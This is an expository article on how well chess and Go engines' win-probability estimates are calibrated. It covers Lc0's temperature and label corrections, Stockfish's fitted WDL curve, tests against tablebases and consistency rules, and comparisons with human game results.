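Move number is a crude guide to when randomness does harm, because some games are settled by move 20 and others are still open at move 60. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains a chess network to play without search, instead sets the temperature equal to the entropy of the network's WDL forecast, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With natural logarithms, Lc0's sample forecast of 39.5% win, 32.4% draw and 28.1% loss would give a temperature of 1.09, and the drawish forecast of 13.4%,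 84.6% and 2% would give 0.49. A forecasting error could sustain itself, because if the network wrongly rates a drawn endgame as open, the temperature stays high and the resulting blunders make the endgame look open.

### Correcting labels after a blunder

Lc0's other remedy is to keep the random moves and change the labels. Before the network trains on finished games, a program called the rescorer uses its "deblunder" function to correct the labels for blunders that the temperature caused.

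The rescorer starts at the last move, with the actual result as the label, and works backwards. At each position, it compares the search's value for the move played with its value for the best move. If the two are close, it passes the label back unchanged. If the move played was much worse, it replaces the label with the search's value for the best move and carries that new label back to earlier positions.

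Suppose White is slightly better in a drawn endgame. On move 60, Black's best move would keep White's value at +0.05, but temperature sampling selects a move that raises it to +0.90, and White goes on to win. Without the correction, every position in the game is labeled +1 for White. With it, the positions after the blunder keep +1, while the position at move 60 and all earlier positions get +0.05, apart from any further correction for an earlier blunder.

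The new label is an estimate from the same network that will be trained on it. If that network wrongly evaluates White as winning, the search may value the best move at +0.6, and the rescorer will copy that error into the labels for the whole opening and middlegame. An actual result would eventually have contradicted the error.

Mixing the search's value into every label has the same weakness. Test52 did this, and so did Lc0's next large run, test60. crem (2019) announced in *End of era* that the run would add a fraction of the search value to the game result. With equal weights, the drawn endgame above would have a label of 0.525 on move 60, halfway between +1 and +0.05. Mixing makes the labels less noisy. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) compares it to knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The search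 acts as the teacher, but its values are averages of the student's own forecasts. In Lc0's small test runs, the network with mixed labels was roughly as strong as the one before it.

Neither remedy removed the gap between training games and ordinary ones. When Lc0 0.30 was released, its strong networks estimated about a 58% chance of a draw from the starting position. Yet Naphthalin wrote that between strong modern engines, White's chances of winning from there were too slim for Armageddon chess, where Black wins if the game is drawn. That release therefore introduced a correction that adjusts the forecast to the players' ratings.

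### Resignation as a calibration test

AlphaGo Zero's training included a small calibration test. To save computing time, the program resigned games that it considered clearly lost. Resigning too early would give the win to the wrong side, so Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted to keep false positives, meaning resigned games that the program could have won, below 5%. They couldn't tell from a resigned game whether the resignation was a mistake, so they turned off resignation in 10% of the games and played these to the end. In a batch of 25,000 games, that made 2,500 in which they could count how often a side fell below a given value and still won. The program adjusted its resignation threshold automatically to keep that fraction under the limit.

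Lc0 adopted a similar rule in August 2018. In Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018), crem wrote that the developers would watch for the evaluation at which resigning was correct 95% of the time and adjust the resignation threshold to match.

The resignation threshold shows how well calibrated the engine is in nearly lost positions. An accurate win probability equals the average of its later values, so among all games in which a side's probability falls to 5% at some point, that side should still win 5%. If 5% of resignations are wrong when the displayed probability is 10%, the engine overestimates the losing side's chances. If the displayed probability has to fall to 2% before the error rate is that low, the engine underestimates them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published the 5% limit on wrong resignations but not the thresholds that met it, so readers can't make this comparison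 for AlphaGo Zero.

Resignation also distorts the labels, in the opposite direction from random moves. Suppose both sides resign when their true chance falls to 5%, and White's true chance is currently 10%. If the probability moves in small steps, it reaches either 5% or 95% before the game ends. Because it has no drift, it reaches 95% first with probability (10 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 5.6%. White therefore wins 5.6% of the games that allow resignation and 10% of those played to the end. If one game in ten is played to the end, White wins 6.0% of games overall, and a network that learned the labels perfectly would underestimate White's chances by 4 points.

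### Stockfish's fitted curve

Stockfish's search produces an internal score that has no fixed meaning, and a separate formula, the WDL model, converts that score into chances of winning, drawing and losing. The developers fit this formula to the results of the engine's test games. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has also tied its displayed evaluation to the formula, so +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning instead of the value of one pawn.

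Next Chess Move, a site that tests each development version of Stockfish, reproduces the developers' notes. The refit of 1 September 2026, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), uses a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/b}}$$

Here $x$ is the internal score, $a$ is the score at which the engine wins half of its games, and $b$ determines how gradually the chance rises around that point. Both depend on the material left on the board, $m$, which the formula counts with the usual piece values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) and divides by 58:

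$$a = -142.7m^3 + 372.4m^2 - 340.7m + 415.2$$
$$b = 5.9m^3 + 15.6m^2 - 30.6m + 69.6$$

The chance of losing is the same formula with $-x$ in place of $x$, and the rest is the chance of a draw. Dividing $x$ by $a$ gives an evaluation that reads +1.00 when the chance of winning is 50%. With 58 units of material on the board, $a$ is 304 and $b$ is 61, which leads to these chances:

| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
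|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.0% | 75% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 96% |

The same internal score gives a lower chance of winning when less material remains. A score of 304 means a 57% chance of winning with all the pieces on the board (78 units of material) but only 37% with 20 units, such as a rook and five pawns on each side.

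To fit the curve, a program counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and evaluation occurs in the test games, as Stockfish's *WDL model* describes. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024), an optimiser then finds the coefficients that make the observed results most probable, which is the same as minimising log loss. The September 2026 fit used 109 million positions from 2.05 million games. The games were between versions of nearly equal strength and started from a book of unbalanced openings, so only half of the positions came from drawn games. An earlier update, Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, used only single-threaded games at the 60-second time control. It also dropped positions with fewer than 17 units of material because they made the fit worse for positions with more material.

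The optimiser's final figure was 0.355. If that is the average log loss, as the method implies, it compares with 1.04 for a program that always forecasts the overall shares of wins, draws and losses. The fitted curve is roughly calibrated on average over these games, but it gives the same estimate for any two positions with the same score and material, even if one is much easier to win. The developers also measured the loss on the same games they used to fit the curve.

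The curve needs frequent refitting because the internal score changes with the engine. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), the score for a 50% chance of winning was 377. That curve would give the September 2026 engine a win probability of only 26% in a position it wins half the time. Strength tests don't catch such errors because the model changes only the displayed numbers, not the moves. The January 2024 update also corrected a shift of eight moves in the previous model.

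Lc0 later adopted the +1.00 convention as a display option. Version 0.25 had used the formula 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × $q$), where $q$ is the probability of a win minus that of a loss. Equal chances of a win and a draw give $q = 0.5$, which that version showed as +0.89. The new option uses the same units as Stockfish, but the two engines' probabilities still come from different games.

### What developers have published

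As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reliability curve for KataGo, Lc0 or any other AlphaZero-style network on self-play games held out of its training. Developers publish playing strength and value loss instead. The value loss is the average of $(z-v)^2$, which is four times the Brier score when there are no draws. It helps developers find broken training. When Lc0 started its test20 run in August 2018, the developers expected this loss to drop suddenly, but it jumped, and they stopped generating games until they had adjusted the training settings.

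The value loss is a poor measure of calibration because most of it reflects how unpredictable the games are. For the invented engine in the previous section, the reliability term was 0.0009 of a Brier score of 0.184. Correcting every forecast would lower the loss by half a percent, which would be hard to see on a training plot. AlphaGo Zero's published prediction errors have a further limitation here because Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured them on professional human games rather than self-play.

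Direct counts of self-play wins are rare. Besides the small 2018 matches with ELF and Leela Zero, the researchers who attacked KataGo measured a self-play baseline to compare with their attack. Stockfish's developers have come closest to a reliability curve. When they introduced the WDL model, they wrote in *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* on Next Chess Move (2020) that its win rates matched the data from a few million games "rather closely", especially between 5% and 95%. That range leaves out the nearly certain forecasts, where a mistake adds the most to log loss.

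## Testing the estimate against perfect play and logical rules

Counting wins takes many games, and the count depends on who plays them. Testers don't need games when a computer can prove the result of perfect play, as it can for every position in small games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and for some Go endgames. For other positions nobody knows that result, but the rules may guarantee that two positions have the same result. If an engine rates two such positions differently, at least one of its estimates is wrong.

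### What a proven result says about an estimate

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describe a chess endgame in which one queen move wins by force and another only draws. Lc0's value head gave the position after the winning move 0.35, an expected score of 67%, although its value under perfect play is +1. The value head learned from the results of training games, so if the stronger side won a third of such games and drew the rest, 67% was the right forecast for those games. An estimate that differs from a position's proven result is therefore not necessarily an error.

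Proven results become informative when the engine rarely spoils them. Take a group of Go positions, of which a share $f$ are proven wins for White. In the engine's own games, White wins a fraction $c$ of the proven wins and a fraction $s$ of the proven losses. White's win rate in self-play is then

$$q = fc + (1-f)s$$

and the proven share exceeds it by

$$f - q = f(1-c) - (1-f)s$$

If neither side throws away more than 1% of its won positions, $1-c$ and $s$ are both at most 0.01, and the proven results and self-play results differ by at most one percentage point. Checking the estimates against either is then almost the same. If the players throw away 10%, the gap can be nearly 10 points. With $f$ = 0.95, for example, White wins 86% of the games. An engine that forecast 86% would be perfectly calibrated on its own games but 9 points underconfident when checked against the proofs.

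A single position can expose an error in the estimate if the engine would almost certainly win from it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied chess puzzles that an Lc0 network fails without search, although its intermediate layers contain the solution. In one puzzle, the side to move can force checkmate by giving up its queen. The network gave that side a 12.3% chance of winning and an 82.3% chance of losing, yet it rated the position after the sacrifice a certain win. With search, Lc0 would put almost all of its visits on the solution in nearly all of these puzzles. The side to move would therefore win almost every self-play game, so 12.3% is also wrong as an estimate of self-play results.

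### Every position in tic-tac-toe

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained a small AlphaZero-style program on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, with 25 visits per move. The game has only a few thousand legal positions, so they could compare the network's raw value with the exact value of every position. The program played optimally in 1,000 test matches against a perfect opponent.

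Its value estimates were much worse than its play. Grupen and colleagues measured the squared difference between the estimated and exact values, which can be as high as 4. The error for a drawn position is at most 1, so any error above 1 means that the network favoured the losing side. Many positions had errors above 1, and a separate cluster had errors above 3.5. In that cluster, the network gave a player who could force a win less than a 7% chance of winning, or gave a player in a lost position more than a 93% chance.

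The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. The average generalisation error, which measures how badly the values carry over to such positions, was 1.44. Calling every position a draw would have given an error of at most 1. Search rarely led the program into these positions in actual games, so the problem stayed hidden there.

A control experiment supports the explanation that the program lacked experience. When Grupen and colleagues started the training games from random legal positions, so that the program saw every one many times, the errors above 3 disappeared. This remedy is impractical in chess or Go, which have too many positions.

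Their own remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. First, the program chooses some moves in its training games by the value head's ratings of the next positions instead of by search. This takes it to positions that search would have skipped and penalises a value head that contradicts the move choice. Second, the program evaluates symmetric copies of each position (rotated, reflected and colour-swapped) and adds to the training data the copy whose value differs most from the original's. Together the changes cut the generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64. The share of positions with errors above 3 fell by a factor of 6.9, to 0.6%.

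In tic-tac-toe on a 4 by 4 board and in Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues could not check every position. Instead, they made the ordinary program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move it considered least promising, and collected the late positions it misjudged. VISA-VIS reduced the average squared error from 2.63 to 1.20 on the 10,241 positions from the 4 by 4 board, and from 2.36 to 1.29 on the 52,768 from Connect Four. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers picked positions the old program had misjudged, and almost any other network would do better on some of them. On the 4 by 4 board, they reduced this bias by keeping only positions that three separately trained networks had all misjudged. Because the positions came from a deliberate search for errors, the original averages also don't indicate how often such errors occur in normal games.

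### Rarity and difficulty

Results from Connect Four are evidence against the idea that errors are larger on rare positions because those positions are harder to evaluate. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes and ranked the positions in their games by how often they occurred. Frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so a few positions made up much of the training data and most appeared very seldom. They then compared the value head's estimates with exact results from a solver.

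The squared error rose steadily as positions became rarer, even though the rare positions were easier to solve. The solver's computing time fell exponentially with rank, since the common positions come early in the game, when a player has to consider many more continuations. Larger networks had smaller errors. In Connect Four the rare positions are also the late ones, so the data can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of the stage of the game.

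In Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a shared board, a larger network did not always help. Nearly all of the most common positions come from the opening, but a small set of late positions also occurs very often, and late positions begin to dominate further down the frequency ranking. At that point the value loss of most networks jumped, by up to a factor of ten. Larger networks predicted the late positions better and the early ones worse, and beyond a certain size they also played worse. Neumann and Gros measured this loss against the results of training games, not against a solver. The results from both games are a reason for testers to report errors separately for common and rare positions, because a sample from ordinary games contains mostly common ones.

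### Chess and Go endgames

Larger games offer proven results only near the end. In chess these come from endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with a few pieces under perfect play. Haque and colleagues tested Lc0 0.27 on all three-piece and four-piece endings in which a wrong move could change the result. They used an early network, taken after 60 updates from random play, and the strongest network of the same run. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their counts for the separate endings gives these totals:

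| Pieces | Positions | Early network alone | Early network, 400 visits | Strong network alone | Strong network, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 54,031 | 568 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Four | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake per 29,000 four-piece positions, and more than half of them came from endings with one pawn on each side. In these endings, the error rate in won positions fell from 0.44% without search to 0.010% at 400 visits and 0.0015% at 1,600.

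These figures count wrong moves and don't measure the accuracy of the value head, which Haque and colleagues left to later work. A tester could measure it in four-piece endings. Lc0 almost never spoils these at 400 visits, so its self-play results should nearly match the tablebase, and the gap in the formula above should be tiny. Chess's 50-move rule complicates the test, because it lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A program can keep a won position won at every turn and still take too long to finish.

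Their case studies include one large value error. In a position where two king moves win and a third only draws, Lc0 valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the better winning move at 0.85. The search ranked the drawing move first until about 12,000 visits. A value of 0.91 corresponds to an expected score of 96%, which is probably too high for a drawn position even in self-play, because Lc0 defends such endings so reliably.

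Go has no tablebases of this kind, but a solver can handle endgames that safe stones divide into separate small areas. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, took 22 such problems, each with White moving first and winning by half a point, from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. They added 22 equivalent versions with clearer boundaries, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and 371 simplified versions of one problem. They ran each test five times and counted how often KataGo chose a move that kept the best result.

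On the 22 original problems, KataGo's strong network succeeded 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% of the time with 100 visits. On the perfectly played continuations, which often have several winning moves, it succeeded 94.3% of the time without search and 98.3% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller doubled the visits ten times, to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell, so more search did not reliably bring it closer to perfect play.

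They also let KataGo play on against the solver at 500 visits per move. It kept its win in 90.8% of the matches starting from the perfectly played continuations. The correct win probability for these positions is 100% if both sides play perfectly, but closer to 90.8% if KataGo plays at 500 visits against a perfect opponent.

In problem C.3, White has a single winning move, but KataGo's win rate for every move, including that one, stayed below 40% in searches of more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move. Judged against perfect play, an estimate below 40% is a severe error. As a forecast of KataGo's own games, it may be about right, because White would start with a losing move and could win only if Black also made a mistake. In a modified version of problem C.11, the win rates of the losing moves instead stayed high.

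Husna and Müller suggest that future work measure win rates separately for winning and losing moves. The rates should approach 100% for winning moves and 0% for losing moves, and similar rates for both would mean that the engine can't distinguish them. This mainly tests the resolution term of the Brier decomposition.

### Positions that must have the same value

Most chess positions are too complex to solve. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Lc0 on such positions by using four rules that need no proven result:

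- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the outcome, so the values before and after must agree.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, a chessboard has no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting the position must leave its value unchanged.
- **Position mirroring.** Exchanging the two players' setups, and giving the move to the other colour, produces an equivalent position.
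- **Recommended moves.** The value should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it considers best.

The last rule is looser than the others. A forecast usually becomes a little more certain as a game moves on, so Fluri and colleagues did not count very small changes as failures.

They used Lc0 0.29 at 400 visits. For the transformations, they generated 200,000 random positions without pawns and recorded the largest difference in value between a position and its rotated or reflected versions. The other rules used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The values run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.25 is 12.5 percentage points of expected score. The table gives the share of positions in which the values differed by more than each amount:

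| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A gap above 0.25 appeared in about 1,200 of the rotated or reflected boards and in about 40 of the mirrored positions. Lc0's design almost guarantees that it passes the mirroring test, because its network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a mirrored position gives it nearly the same input. The rotated or reflected boards have no pawns, and such positions would be rare in its training, so their higher failure rate fits the link between rarity and value error. The comparison can't prove the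 link, because the two tests differed in both the rule and the type of position.

Some failures were large enough to decide a game. In one position from a master game, Lc0 recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move its estimate for Black was 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

### More search and a hunt for failures

Fluri and colleagues varied the amount of search only for the recommended-move rule. Differences above 0.25 appeared in 11.2% of positions with a single visit, 0.2% at 400 visits and 0.03% at 3,200 visits. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits cut these failures by a factor of about 6.6, but it cut the share of differences above 0.05 only by a factor of three, from 19.5% to 6.5%. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the failures fell along nearly a straight line, so each further improvement needs several times more computing.

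A genetic algorithm also searched for failures. It started with 1,000 random boards without pawns, kept those whose value changed most when the board was turned by 180 degrees, combined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again with new boards. Lc0 searched with 1,600 visits. The difference was above 0.75 for 0.01% of random boards, compared with 0.09% in the algorithm's first run and 0.2% and 0.08% in two repeats. Small differences became less common, with the share above 0.05 falling from 15% to about 9%, because the algorithm selects for large ones. These shares depend on the search method, so they don't estimate how often Lc0 fails in ordinary games, but they show that a random sample can miss a class of severe errors. Others have applied the same idea to Go, with pairs of positions that differ by one stone.

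### What a difference proves

If two positions have the same true value and the estimates differ by $d$, at least one estimate is off by $d/2$ or more, whatever the true value is. For Lc0, a difference of 0.25 means an error of at least 6 percentage points of expected score in at least one of the two positions, but the tester can't tell which. Like Spight's comparison of one engine at different amounts of search, this test gives only a minimum for the error.

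Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A program that gave 0 to every position would pass all four. An engine can also misjudge a position in the same way in every orientation, which rotating the board would not reveal. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no failures does not mean there are none.

The rules also differ in which games they apply to. A forced move does not change the outcome, whoever is playing, so the estimates before and after it must agree for self-play, human games and perfect play. Rotated or mirrored positions have equal values under perfect play, but an engine that evaluates them differently may also play them differently. Its self-play win rates from the two positions could then differ, and both estimates could be correct for self-play.

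Inconsistency also does not establish miscalibration, because errors in single positions can cancel out within a bin. The many extreme differences in Stockfish 15.1 are weak evidence for Fluri and colleagues' conclusion that its conversion from internal scores to win probabilities was not calibrated, and only game results could settle the question. Fluri and colleagues ran Stockfish's neural-network version with 81,000 search nodes, chosen to match Lc0's strength at 400 visits, while the developers fit the conversion to games with 60 seconds per side. They also note that Stockfish reports 100% as soon as a win is likely enough, whereas Lc0 does so only for a forced mate, which inflates Stockfish's differences.

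### Later tests

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated a similar 2023 study of Stockfish by Méndez and colleagues. In the original study, Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead, and the test positions were largely random positions, endgames and checkmate problems. Under the same conditions, Stockfish's evaluations of a position and its mirror image still differed by more than a pawn, and by a wide relative margin, in about 10% of cases. For positions from real games, the share was close to 1%. The differences shrank further at a depth of 20 half-moves, and in a sample of 200 realistic positions they all disappeared as the search went deeper.

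Some inconsistencies remained at the search depths that players use. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns in a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, but put Black ahead by 2.17 pawns in the mirrored position.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, and the order affects which lines the search cuts off. When they forced the same order on both boards, 95% of the differences in random positions disappeared completely at depth 10, but only 10% did at depth 20. They concluded that the behaviour is a feature of the search and not a bug, since correcting it would slow the engine down without making it stronger. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to win games, but a player who reads the evaluation at a fixed depth still gets a number that depends partly on an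 arbitrary move order.

Left-right reflection needs particular care in chess because the king and queen start on different files. A chess study of language models, titled *Beyond Accuracy* like the satellite-image paper, reflected 500 positions this way. Castling was still possible in 349 of the originals, so their reflections were only roughly equivalent.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the full set of Lc0 tests on a newer network. The closest work is a set of puzzles by Sandmann and colleagues, who checked a later Lc0 network's value before and after the winning move. In one puzzle, the estimated chance of winning rose from 8.3% to 99.3% after the correct move, and in another from 4.5% to 97.9%. These values were computed without search, and the researchers selected positions where the network chose the wrong move, so the puzzles don't show how common such jumps are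 when Lc0 plays normally.

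## Testing the estimate on human games

Most people who read an engine's win probability are reviewing a game between two humans. The engine's estimate is for games it plays against itself, so a player whose position it puts at 80% may have had a much lower chance of winning. To measure the difference, a tester can use the same procedure as in the self-play test, but have the engine evaluate positions from finished human games and compare its estimates with the results.

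### Choosing whose games to count

A self-play test has the same player on both sides, but human players range from beginners to grandmasters, with anywhere from one minute to several hours each. The tester therefore has to fix a rating band, a time control and a maximum rating gap, and draw a separate reliability curve for each combination. The tester also counts resignations and losses on time, because human games often end that way. Unlike an engine's resignations, these results don't depend on the estimate under test.

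*How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, uses a simple version of the design. It compares the engine's evaluation at move 10 with players' scores at five rating levels from 1200 to 2400 and several time controls, using 3,000 games for each combination. Because the move number is fixed, each game supplies only one position. But the averages become imprecise once the 3,000 games are sorted by evaluation. If 600 of them fall into one bin, chance alone can move that bin's average score by about 4 percentage points either way.

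Human results can differ from a correct self-play forecast because humans make more mistakes, because one player is stronger than the other, or because the position is harder for one side to play. A simple formula keeps these apart. Let $p$ be the engine's forecast of the expected score, $q$ the expected score in the human games, and $d$ the rating difference in favour of the side in question:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = s\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + r\,d + h$$

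Mistakes by both players push $s$ below 1, which flattens the reliability curve. A rating gap shifts the curve up or down by $r\,d$, and $h$ is the remaining effect of the particular position. The formula is a simplification because the three effects may not simply add, but it shows why the tester has to control for the rating gap before drawing any conclusion about mistakes.

Suppose equally rated players score 68% from some position. On the standard Elo scale, a player 200 points stronger than the opponent would score 87% from there, and one 200 points weaker would score 40%. If the sample contains equal numbers of both, the average is 64%, and the calibration curve looks flatter even though nobody played below their rating. In real games the stronger player is more often the one with the advantage. If that is true in 70% of the sample, the average is 73%, and the curve looks too steep.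 Ignoring the ratings can therefore bias the result in either direction.

### Two curves for chess

Lichess converts Stockfish's evaluation into an expected score with one fixed formula, where $cp$ is the advantage in centipawns:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,cp}}, \qquad k = 0.00368208$$

The log-odds of this score are $k \cdot cp$, so $k$ alone determines how steep the curve is. According to jk_182's *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, Lichess based the formula on games between strong amateurs with Lichess ratings of 2300. jk_182 suspected that it would underestimate grandmasters in classical games, which last for hours.

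jk_182 ran Stockfish on about 4,500 games from the previous two years, taken from top tournaments, large open events and the Chess Olympiad, and kept only those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. The average score rose more steeply with advantage than the Lichess formula predicts. A least-squares fit to the averages gave $k = 0.007545$, about twice the Lichess value. A one-pawn advantage for a grandmaster is therefore worth about as much as a two-pawn advantage for the Lichess players.

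But the steeper curve predicted higher scores than the grandmasters achieved from about +3.00 upwards. jk_182 then tried a curve based on the arctangent, which approaches 100% more slowly, and the best fit was $k = 0.007851$. The table assumes the usual form for turning an arctangent into a probability, $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(k\,cp)$. The table's last column comes from the curve that Stockfish's developers fitted to the engine's own games in September 2026, with 58 units of material on the board.

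| Evaluation | Lichess formula | Grandmasters, logistic | Grandmasters, arctangent | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 55% | 59% | 62% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 59% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| +1.50 | 63% | 76% | 78% | 96% |
| +3.00 | 75% | 91% | 87% | 100% |

At +1.50, Stockfish is almost certain to win against itself, while a grandmaster playing another human still fails to win quite often. At +0.50, the advantage helps grandmasters more than it helps the engine, because Stockfish draws 92% of its games against itself from there, whereas a human defender sometimes goes wrong. Human errors therefore flatten the curve at large advantages but not always at small ones, at least in chess. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap at +0.50, because both grandmaster curves are smooth fits to the whole range.

 

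The grandmasters were stronger than the Lichess players and also had much more time, so the doubling of $k$ can't be attributed to skill alone. A fitted $k$ is also specific to the engine version used, because the meaning of Stockfish's centipawn changed when the developers tied +1.00 to a 50% chance of winning. jk_182 evaluated both curves on the games used to fit them. The arctangent slightly underestimated the largest advantages. jk_182 preferred this to overestimating them because anyone can spoil a winning position, but for calibration, errors of the same size count equally in either direction.

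### The same advantage for engines and club players

Most chess players are rated far below 2300. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Daniel Keren's study of limited cheating, mainly used Stockfish at a setting meant to play at 1500, with a full-strength engine occasionally choosing a move for White. To find out how far the results would apply to people, Keren ran a small comparison of these weakened engines with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520.

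The forecast in this comparison is not Stockfish's raw number. Keren first corrected it with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, using the results of games between the weakened engines and a separate curve for each move number. The table gives White's average final score after reaching a given corrected forecast at move 15 or move 30, with the gap between engines and humans in percentage points:

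| Forecast | Engines, move 15 | Humans, move 15 | Gap, move 15 | Engines, move 30 | Humans, move 30 | Gap, move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 2 | 57% | 52% | 5 |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 6 | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| 65% | 62% | 55% | 7 | 64% | 57% | 7 |
| 70% | 64% | 56% | 8 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| 75% | 67% | 58% | 9 | 81% | 64% | 17 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the engines' score rises by 14 percentage points at move 15 and 24 at move 30, while the humans' score rises by 7 and 12. The human curve is about half as steep at both moves, as expected if mistakes flatten it. A club player given a 75% corrected forecast at move 15 scores only 58%.

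Keren puts the average gap at 0.08 and subtracts this from the engine results to estimate what human cheaters would gain. Subtracting the same amount everywhere is crude, because the gap ranges from 0.02 in one cell to 0.17 in another.

If the correction had worked, the engines' scores would match the forecasts, but where the forecast is 75%, they score 67% at move 15 and 81% at move 30. Keren doesn't explain the difference, and the table gives no sample sizes, so some of it may be noise. The engines and the humans may also differ in strength, because Stockfish's 1500 setting and a Lichess rating of 1500 are on different scales. Stockfish weakens itself by adding random bias to its choice of moves, which is not how people make mistakes. Keren attributes the humans' lower scores to calculation errors and time pressure, which is plausible, but a mismatch between the scales could explain part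 of the gap.

### Level positions that favour one side

Curves like these average over all positions with the same evaluation. Park tested whether results differ between such positions, using openings that Stockfish evaluates as level. The data were Lichess games from October 2025 between players rated at least 1000.

Park first screened 253,691 common positions with a quick Stockfish 18 search. Of the positions that passed, 7,465 had occurred at least 1,000 times in the first half of the month, and Park searched these to a depth of 28 half-moves. He kept the 1,661 whose evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and roughly stable over the last three search depths. As a cross-check, Lc0 searched 800 nodes for each of these positions and rated all but one close to level.

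White's average score in such a position depends partly on who plays it, since White may be the stronger player in some lines. Park therefore fitted a model that predicts White's score from the rating gap, the rating level and the time control. The model predicts 51.5% for White in a blitz game between equally rated players, because moving first helps. The position's skew is the average of White's actual score minus the predicted score. If White scores 54% where the model predicts 51%, the skew is +0.03.

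Some skew will appear by chance in any sample, so Park measured each position's skew twice, using different players. Park randomly split the 1.14 million accounts into two groups and kept only games between players in the same group. This discarded half of the 16.1 million occurrences but left two sets of games with no account in common. Park then subtracted the average skew of each opening family, so that an opening that generally favors White could not produce the result, and tested how well the skews in one group predicted those in the other.

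The slope of that relationship was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.74. A position that did 3 points better for White than its family's average in the first group did about 2 points better in the second. When Park shuffled the second group's measurements among the positions of each family, none of 1,000 shuffles produced a slope that large. Noise in the first measurement pulls the slope towards zero even if the true skews are identical. Park estimated that 65.5% of the variation in the first group was real. Dividing the slope by that share to correct for noise gives 0.691/0.655 = 1.05, so the skews seem to carry over in full.

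The pattern also held in later games. Park repeated the measurement on games from June 2026, with the positions and the method fixed in advance, and the October skews predicted the June ones with a slope of 0.90. Among June games in which neither account had appeared in the October analysis, the slope was 1.01. The skews of players rated below 1500 and above 1800 agreed less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.40, although noise in both measurements accounts for much of the disagreement.

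Several robustness checks moved the slope outside the ±0.05 range that Park had set beforehand. Removing accounts with fast-changing ratings lowered it to 0.51, and keeping one position per game lowered it to about 0.56, both still far from zero. The result was unclear only for classical games, which made up 0.9% of the data and had a slope of 0.20 with an interval that includes zero.

The skew is typically small, with a median size of about 0.018, or 2 percentage points of expected score. Even that is probably too high, because the least common positions have about 500 occurrences per group, so chance alone gives them an error of about 2 points. In 71 positions the skew was at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups, and in 4 it was at least 0.10. These include both sharp gambits and quiet positions. Near equality, 100 Lichess rating points are worth about 0.1 of expected score,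 so a skew of 0.05 is like facing an opponent 50 points stronger.

A reliability curve would miss these skews because they largely cancel within the bin around 50%. They favoured White in both groups in 566 positions and Black in both groups in 671. For players rated about 1500, the flattening in Keren's table is several times larger than the typical skew. An engine's 50% is a reasonable forecast for most level openings, and the exceptions matter mainly to someone who plays one of the 71.

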